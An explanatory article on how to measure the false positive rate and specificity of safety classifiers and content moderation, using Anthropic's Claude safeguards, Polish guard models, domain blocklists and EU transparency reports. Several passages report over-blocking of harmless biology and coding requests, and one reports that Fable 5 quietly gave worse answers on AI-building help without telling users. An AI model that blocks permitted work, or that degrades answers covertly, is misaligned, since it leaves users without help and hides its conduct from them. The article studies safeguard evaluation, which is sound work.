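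The successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), reports a shadow deployment, in which a classifier runs on live traffic and records its classifications without acting on them. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A month of queries to a popular model is a large enough sample that chance has little effect on this rate, so the main uncertainty is how many of the flags were correct.

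The 0.05% figure counts flags per query and the earlier 0.38% counts extra refusals per conversation, so they aren't directly comparable, though Anthropic presents the change as a large improvement. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 1% of conversations with 20 queries would contain a flag. Flags probably cluster in a few conversations, so the real share would be lower, but a rate per query still tends to be lower than a rate per conversation.

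The successor paper also compares four systems by the share of production queries they refused and by how well they resisted paid attackers. It counts a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack method gets detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions.

| System | Production queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design (separate input and output filters) | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
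| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Even the older design refused only 0.073% of queries, so the new architecture did not cause most of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%. Stricter thresholds, a different list of forbidden topics and the change of unit are more likely causes. The final system refused more queries than the two before it but used far less compute. The vulnerability counts are evidence about sensitivity to skilled attackers, not about specificity, and they are too small to distinguish the last three systems.

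### One figure under several names

The 2025 paper's abstract reports an increase in "refusals", which its results section calls an increase in "false-positive rates". The paper also uses "false-positive rate" for the share of Claude.ai traffic refused by an early prototype (44%) and by an improved version (1.74%). The 2026 paper calls its 0.05% both a "flag rate" and a "refusal rate", and its introduction lists lower false positive rates among the achievements.

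Calling the flag rate a false positive rate hardly matters for the prototype's 44%, but it does for the newest system's 0.05%. If 0.02% of traffic were harmful and the newest system caught all of it, its false positive rate would be 0.03%.

A flag rate also depends on which stage of a system raised the flag. The final system in the 2026 paper begins with a low-compute check of the model's internal activations, which passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second, more accurate classifier. OpenAI's biology safeguards, which the paper cites, begin with a filter that checks only whether content is about biology. By design, most of what such a filter flags is harmless, so a flag rate means little unless the developer says which stage it describes.

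### Setting thresholds on unread conversations

A classifier scores each conversation, and developers choose the threshold above which it blocks. For the 2025 paper, Anthropic searched for the thresholds that stopped the most attacks within set limits on false positives. In addition to the limits on longer WildChat conversations and OR-Bench, it allowed the filters to flag up to 5% of single-turn WildChat conversations. For the 2026 paper, Anthropic set most of the classifiers it compared to flag 0.1% of WildChat.

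Some WildChat users may have asked for things the classifier is meant to stop. Suppose a developer wants a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, counts every flag as a false positive, and so sets the classifier to flag 100 of 100,000 WildChat conversations. If 50 of those 100 are harmful, the actual false positive rate is 0.05%, and the developer could have lowered the threshold until the classifier raised another 50 false alarms.

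A threshold stricter than intended lowers sensitivity. If the scores of harmful and harmless conversations follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier that would catch 90% of harmful conversations at a true false positive rate of 0.1% catches 86% at 0.05%, and one that would catch 50% catches 42%. The developer underestimates specificity, and the classifier misses harm that it could have caught within the intended limit.

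A classifier cannot reach high sensitivity when the share of harmful conversations exceeds the flag-rate limit. If 0.12% of conversations were harmful, even a perfect classifier could catch only five in six within that limit. Requests for help with chemical or biological weapons are probably much rarer than 0.12% in WildChat, but Anthropic gives no count. The method would fail for a classifier that looks for common problems such as hate or vulgar language, which can make up 2% or more of messages.

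Two results in the 2026 paper suggest that limiting the flag rate on WildChat controls false alarms only loosely. The first two systems in the table, which Anthropic set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production queries. WildChat may contain more harmful requests than Claude's traffic, or more harmless ones that look harmful. Anthropic also set the activation check and separate classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and found that the activation check flagged more benign scientific requests, so it had lower specificity on these hard cases.

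The opposite mistake is to choose thresholds on a set with almost no harmless text. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a Polish safety classifier that they first tuned on Gadzi Język, a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts, 505 of them about crime. The resulting threshold for crime was so low that the classifier flagged every safe text they tested. They then tuned the same classifier on 4,522 texts, of which 1,741 were safe. The false positive rate fell to 5.5%, but the average F1 on the harmful prompts fell from 0.70 to 0.50.

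### Reading only the flagged prompts

A false positive rate can be calculated from a flag rate by reading the flagged cases. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) ran their own Polish guard and several competing guards on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users of language models. Two annotators read every prompt that any guard had flagged, and a third settled disagreements. They judged each prompt under each guard's own policy, so a guard was not penalized for following a strict policy.

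The published percentages imply these counts. The figures 0.1B, 1B and so on give each guard's size in billions of parameters.

| Guard | Flagged | Harmful when read | Flag rate | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B, version 1.1 | 85 | 66 | 2.83% | 0.63% |
| Bielik Guard 0.1B, version 1.0 | 110 | 74 | 3.67% | 1.20% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 6.87% | 4.70% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 10.77% | 9.30% |
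| Llama Guard 3 1B | 537 | 42 | 17.90% | 16.50% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 19.37% | 17.17% |

An evaluator who assumed all 3,000 prompts were harmless would have reported a specificity of 97.2% for the newer Bielik Guard, whose true specificity is about 99.4%. That guard's flag rate is 4.5 times its false-alarm rate, while Qwen3Guard's is only an eighth higher than its false-alarm rate. As the flag-rate formula predicts, the assumption overstates false alarms by the largest factor for the guard that raises the fewest.

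The last column slightly understates the false positive rate, because Wróbel and colleagues divided the wrong flags by all 3,000 prompts instead of only the harmless ones. The sample contained at least 66 harmful prompts, so the newer Bielik Guard wrongly flagged 19 of at most 2,934 harmless prompts, a rate of at least about 0.65% instead of 0.63%. Chance adds more uncertainty, since 19 wrong flags are compatible with a long-run rate between about 0.4% and 1.0%.

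Anthropic could make the same calculation by reading a small sample of flags. If reviewers read 100 random flags from the shadow deployment and found 70 wrong, the false positive rate would be about 70% of 0.05%, or 0.035%, plus or minus roughly 0.005 percentage points.

### The harm that nobody flagged

The annotators read only the prompts a guard had flagged, so the study shows little about how much harm the guards missed. If 100 of the 3,000 prompts were harmful under Bielik Guard's policy, the newer version caught 66% of them and had a false positive rate of 0.66%. If 300 were harmful, it caught 22% and had a false positive rate of 0.70%. A guard could therefore be fairly sensitive or very poor and have almost the same specificity.

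Wróbel and colleagues say they cannot calculate recall for this reason, but their counts give an upper limit. The older version of Bielik Guard found 74 harmful prompts under the same policy, so the newer version, with 66, caught at most 89% of all harmful prompts. The two versions differ only in their thresholds, which the developers changed because the older version flagged too many prompts about crime. The change removed 17 false alarms and eight correct detections. Reading only the newer version's flags would have missed those eight and made the change seem to have no downside.

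On Gadzi Język, the same change cut recall from 70.2% to 55.7%. Wróbel and colleagues defend the tradeoff, arguing that frequent false alarms lead users to distrust a guard or turn it off.

Górski and colleagues measured Bielik Guard's recall on another benchmark, PolyGuard, using thresholds they chose themselves. Bielik Guard caught 43.8% of harmful prompts written plainly and 33.1% of those framed as role-play or fiction. The exact figures deserve some caution because the researchers were comparing it with their own product and the benchmark was machine-translated into Polish. Still, the results suggest that a guard with a specificity above 99% on ordinary prompts may miss more than half of the harmful ones.

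### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's later announcements about its live safeguards mostly report flag rates or changes in them. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, published when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, reported that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Flagged requests fell back to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The 5% figure does not show how many of the flags were mistakes.

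Many of those flags were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging more often, but Anthropic gives no figure for the increase.

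Anthropic's documents differ on whether a block inside the margin is a false positive. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) counts blocks of very low-risk requests in the margin as false positives. The Fable 5.1 system card defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Read literally, that definition excludes the margin, because Anthropic intends to block those requests. The same verdicts could then give a classifier a high or a low specificity, depending on the definition.

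In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Comparing two classifiers on the same traffic avoids part of the labelling problem. If both catch the same harmful requests, the difference in flags consists only of harmless or newly permitted requests. On that assumption, at least about 85% of the original biology fallbacks were unnecessary under the new rules. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still "generally" triggers for harmful and dual-use research content, which supports the assumption but doesn't establish it for live traffic.

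A policy change can also reduce false positives. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because users may now search for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. Suppose 100 blocked requests count as false positives under the new policy and 40 of them are vulnerability searches. Allowing those searches lowers the total to 60, even if the classifier is no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

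According to the most recent figures, in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, so if there were no other kinds, roughly three-quarters of the earlier blocks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. If they also catch as much of the harm in ordinary traffic, the drop is a gain in specificity. If they catch less, some of the blocks that disappeared were correct.

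### What blocked users reported

The flag rate can average below 5% of sessions and still be near 100% in one field. Suppose 3% of sessions concern biology and the safeguards flag all of them, plus 1% of the rest. The average is about 4%, but a biologist would find the model unusable for work. Anthropic has since confirmed that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

User complaints fit that account. ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, an Italian news report from June, describes researchers, developers and security specialists complaining of many false positives within hours of the launch. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. An anonymous biologist wrote in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that the launch safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. Blocked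 users have more reason to write than other users, so these reports show which harmless requests trigger the safeguards but not how often.

Tests on exam questions measure block rates on prompts that are fairly safe to label harmless. A self-published test by seconds0 found that Fable 5 blocked between 53% and 100% of questions in high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine. It blocked high-school biology more often than virology (100% against 73%). The samples are small and the author is anonymous, but biomedical tests by Okonkwo and colleagues also found refusal rates of up to 99.4%. Fable 5 blocked none of the 15 computer security questions in the seconds0 test. With so few questions, the true rate could still be as high as about 20%, and questions about concepts may not resemble the coding tasks on which Anthropic expected more false alarms.

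The August update should have removed many of these blocks, since Anthropic expects far fewer fallbacks on health and classroom questions. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still goes to a weaker model. A toxicologist developing a drug will regard the switch as a false positive, but under Anthropic's policy it is a correct block of a dual-use request.

Some interventions were not visible to users, who therefore could not report them. According to ilsoftware.it, Fable 5 at launch also limited its help with building advanced AI systems by quietly giving worse answers instead of showing a fallback. After protests, Anthropic announced that it would make these interventions visible.

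## User reports, appeals and random checks after deployment

After a classifier is deployed, evaluators can find its mistakes through user complaints, appeals and random checks. Complaints and appeals mostly reveal false positives, and only those that someone noticed and disputed, so an evaluator who counts nothing else will overstate specificity. Random checks can reveal both false positives and false negatives, but harmful content is so rare that reviewers may have to read tens of thousands of items to learn how much the classifier missed.

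### Complaints about blocked websites

In *Indicator of Benignity*, Liu, Sun and colleagues analysed six years of complaints to a security company that builds detectors for malicious internet domains, such as those that host malware or phishing pages. More than 65,000 organisations use the company's detections in their firewalls. A customer who thinks a blocked domain is harmless can ask the company to unblock it, and the researchers who built the detectors then investigate.

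Between 2019 and 2024, customers sent 123,491 such requests, and the company accepted 98% of them, covering 118,093 domains. Customers complained only once about 97.7% of these domains, but the company unblocks a domain after the first accepted complaint, so nobody else has a reason to complain. The single complaints therefore don't necessarily mean that many errors go unreported, since other customers might have complained if the first had stayed silent.

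A second experiment gives better evidence of unreported errors. Liu and colleagues built a program that searches the web for trustworthy evidence that a flagged domain is legitimate. The company's detectors flagged 15 million domains in two months of 2025. The program found such evidence for 6,571 of them, and the company's researchers agreed that 4,338 of those were false positives. The company accepts an average of about 3,400 customer complaints in two months, so the program found more errors than customers usually do. It did so even though it counts only evidence that it can trace back to a government organisation.

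Liu and colleagues acknowledge that customers may not notice a wrongly blocked domain, or may unblock it in their own firewall without telling the company. Even if such errors do little harm, as the paper argues, they still count against specificity. One detector, which looks for subdomains that attackers secretly create under legitimate domains, flagged about 200 domains a day and received no complaints in six years. The lack of complaints may mean that the detector is very accurate, or that hardly anyone tries to visit those addresses.

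Complaints also arrive slowly. Customers sent about 23% of them within 30 days of the detection and half within 120 days. An evaluator who stopped counting after a month would miss about three-quarters of the errors that customers eventually reported.

Some accepted complaints make the detector's specificity look too low if they are counted as false positives. Many of these were about small-business websites that had been hacked when the detector flagged them but were clean by the time someone complained, so the detector was right.

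Before blocking anything, the company checks its detections against an allowlist of popular sites, including those that have stayed among the top million for 30 days. Liu and colleagues asked whether a longer allowlist would prevent the remaining errors. Several public popularity lists combined covered only about 38% of the sites in the complaints, and about half ranked below 5 million in Google's data on Chrome users. A list long enough to include those would also let through many malicious domains.

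Popular sites therefore make a poor test of specificity. Suppose customers visit a million harmless domains, including 200,000 on the allowlist, which the system never blocks. If it wrongly blocks 0.1% of the other 800,000, or 800 domains, its true specificity is 99.92%. An evaluator who used only allowlisted sites as the harmless class would measure 100%, however many small businesses the system blocked. Even without the allowlist, popular sites would probably be easier negatives than small businesses' sites, which seldom have strong security and which hackers can make look malicious.

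### What European platforms must report

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and give these indicators for each official language.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that the Act specifies neither the reference standard nor the content on which to measure accuracy. Ordinary accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is misleading when violations are rare. They built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million news site comments, 5.9% of which were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only a third of the toxic comments. A filter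 that removed nothing would have been 94% accurate. They recommend reporting precision and recall instead of accuracy.

The first reports to use a common EU template appeared in February 2026 and covered the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the accuracy, precision and recall that eight platforms reported. Specificity is not among these figures, but it follows from them if all three come from the same test set:

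share of violations in the test set = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

The last two columns of the table give this share and the resulting specificity. Both are approximate because the platforms rounded their figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations | Implied specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | About 1% or less | Over 99.9% |
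| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% | Over 99.9% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% | Over 99.7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 75% | About 90% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | Over 90% | Under 60% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% | About 99.4% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% | Over 99.99% |

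YouTube's system looks accurate because about 1% of the test set violated the rules and the system flagged almost nothing. TikTok's figures are consistent only if more than nine in ten test cases were violations. In that case, the test set contained so few harmless videos that the implied specificity is a poor guide to how TikTok treats ordinary videos. Snapchat's figures cannot come from a single test set, because a precision of 94% and a recall of 95% require an accuracy of at least about 89%, which is higher than the accuracy reported. They may be averages over different groups of content. The implied specificities therefore can't be used to rank the platforms.

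Outsiders have few other ways to check the figures. The EU also runs a public database of individual moderation decisions, which Trujillo and colleagues compared with the reports. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against users' content, but the database contained only 170,000.

### Counting successful appeals as the only errors

The second round of common-format reports came out in August 2026. According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported removing about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of the year, 94.1% of them without human review. Unless TikTok also checks a sample, a person reviews one of these removals only if the user appeals.

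The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. Nobody knows how many unappealed decisions were also wrong.

allAfrica's *TikTok Removes Over 750,000 Videos for Platform Violations in Kenya* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, users worldwide published more than 42.2 billion videos, and TikTok removed 188.3 million and reinstated about 6.3 million after successful appeals. If 30% of appeals succeeded, as they did across platforms in the EU, users appealed about 21 million removals and did not appeal the other 167 million. The table shows how the false positive rate depends on how many of those 167 million were removed by mistake.

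| Share of unappealed removals that were wrong | Wrong removals | Share of all removals that were wrong | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.3 million | 3.3% | 0.015% |
| 5% | 14.7 million | 7.8% | 0.035% |
| 10% | 23.0 million | 12% | 0.055% |
| 30% | 56.5 million | 30% | 0.13% |

Counting only successful appeals as errors means choosing the first row, which gives the lowest possible false positive rate for these figures and so the highest specificity. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because people whose videos were harmless have more reason to appeal. Still, if only one in ten unappealed removals was wrong, the actual false positive rate would be almost four times the one calculated from appeals. Unlike the doctors in the partial verification studies, who left most negative results unchecked, the platform leaves most positive results unchecked.

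A rejected appeal does not prove that the removal was right either, since the platform is judging its own decision. The DSA also lets users take disputes to independent settlement bodies. In the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned 52% of the decisions by Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Users who go that far probably have unusually strong cases, so 52% is not an estimate of the platforms' overall error rate.

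The number of successful appeals also depends on how easy it is to appeal. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes a preliminary finding that Meta's procedures for challenging moderation decisions do not comply with the law. A platform that makes appeals difficult will reverse fewer decisions and, by this measure, seem to have higher specificity.

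### Reading a random sample

Reviewers can avoid relying on users by choosing cases at random. They can estimate precision with little reading, because they only need to check flagged posts. If they read 400 random flagged posts and find that 80% are violations, the margin of error is about four percentage points. They can then estimate the false positive rate from the precision and the flag rate, as with the Polish chatbot prompts. Judging the posts can be hard. Wei and colleagues note that many false positives are borderline, and that deciding whether a post is illegal may require a lawyer.

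Recall takes much more work to measure because reviewers must also find the violations the classifier missed, which are scattered among all the unflagged posts. Wei and colleagues calculated how many random items reviewers must read to estimate the share of violations to within a fifth of its value with 95% confidence.

| Share of unflagged items that are violations | Items to read | Violations found, on average |
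|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 865 | 87 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,508 | 95 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95,941 | 96 |

The accuracy of the estimate depends mainly on how many violations the reviewers find, and they need nearly a hundred. If 1 in 1,000 items is a violation, they would have to read about 96,000 items to find that many. At 600 comments an hour, the annotator's pace in Wei and colleagues' study of Reddit, this would take 160 hours. Halving the margin of error would take four times as long.

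Stratified sampling uses a classifier's scores to decide where to look, so reviewers read fewer posts. Suppose a million unflagged posts include 1,000 violations. The 10,000 posts with the highest scores contain 800 of them, and the other 990,000 contain 200. Reviewers read about 4,400 random posts from the high-scoring group and 22,700 from the rest. They multiply the share of violations found in each group by the group's size and add the results. Reading these roughly 27,000 posts gives the same margin of error as reading about 96,000 in a simple random sample. The Begg–Greenes correction scales up checked cases in the same way.

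A poor classifier makes stratified sampling less efficient but does not bias the estimate, because the sample includes posts from every group and people label each sampled post. Skipping the low-scoring group would bias it. In this example, that would leave out a fifth of the missed violations, making the classifier's sensitivity look too high but hardly changing its specificity.

Reviewers don't know in advance where the violations are, so Wei and colleagues recommend dividing the items into equal-sized groups by score, labelling a small pilot sample from each, and then reading more from the groups whose labels vary most. In a simulation with toxic comments, this cut the number of labels needed from 2,247 to about 940. On six Reddit forums, with a classifier trained on a different forum, it needed 15% to 42% fewer labels.

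They also used the Reddit samples to estimate how many personal attacks moderators removed. On the politics forum, 7% of the visible comments were personal attacks, while moderators removed only 0.77% of all comments. Even if every removed comment was a personal attack, moderators caught only about a tenth of the attacks. The same calculation gives 84% for a legal advice forum, but moderators there also remove many off-topic comments, so the true figure is probably lower. Assuming every removal was correct inflates sensitivity here, just as it inflates specificity when platforms count only successful appeals as errors.

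### How a platform estimates prevalence

*Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook estimates the prevalence of violations in the content that its classifiers leave up. For each type of violation, reviewers label about 1,000 items a day, and the company pools 30 days of labels. It divides the items into five to ten groups by classifier score, estimates the share of violations in each group, and weights each share by the size of its group.

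Some violations are so rare that reviewers find none for days. At a prevalence of 3 in 10,000, a simple random sample of 30,000 items would contain only about nine violations. If a sample contained none, an estimate based on the labels alone would be zero. Facebook therefore calculates as if reviewers had seen one extra violation and one extra harmless item, spread evenly over the groups. For rare violations, it reports the upper end of the 95% range to regulators, so the reported prevalence is more likely to be too high than too low. A sensitivity calculated from it would tend to be too low.

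Snap's *Transparency Report* for the first half of 2024 also estimates that 1 in 10,000 views on Snapchat was of content that broke the rules. This prevalence figure counts views, while removal totals count posts or accounts, so the two cannot be combined directly to calculate sensitivity.

### The proactive rate

Meta's proactive rate is the share of the content it acted on that it found before any user reported it. The company presents the rate as an indicator of how effectively it detects violations. The rate shows how much Meta relies on users to find the content it acts on, but it leaves out every violation that neither Meta nor its users found.

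Suppose users publish 10,000 violating posts. The company's classifiers find 950, users report another 50, and the company removes all 1,000. The other 9,000 stay up. The proactive rate is 95%, but the classifiers' sensitivity is 9.5%. If users stopped reporting posts, the proactive rate would rise to 100%, although the classifiers would be no better.

When Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed internal documents in 2021, critics objected to the company's published proactive rate for hate speech, which was about 97%. One of the documents estimated that Facebook acted on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech. Both figures can be true, because the estimate is a share of all hate speech and the proactive rate is a share of the hate speech that Facebook removed. Facebook replied that prevalence was a better measure of its efforts, which also include showing some posts to fewer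 people instead of removing them.

The two shares are still easy to confuse. Identity Magazine's *TikTok Strengthens Platform Safety Across MENA* (2026) gives TikTok's proactive rate in Egypt as 99.6% and says that "nearly all violative content was identified and removed before it was reported by users". The rate covers only the 3.6 million videos that TikTok removed. TikTok later restored about 146,000 of them, or 4%, after appeals, so not all the removed videos were violations.

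Wrong removals can raise the proactive rate. If the classifiers in the example also removed 1,000 harmless posts that no user had reported, the company would have found 1,950 of its 2,000 removed posts before users reported them. Its proactive rate would rise from 95% to 97.5%, while the classifiers' specificity would fall.
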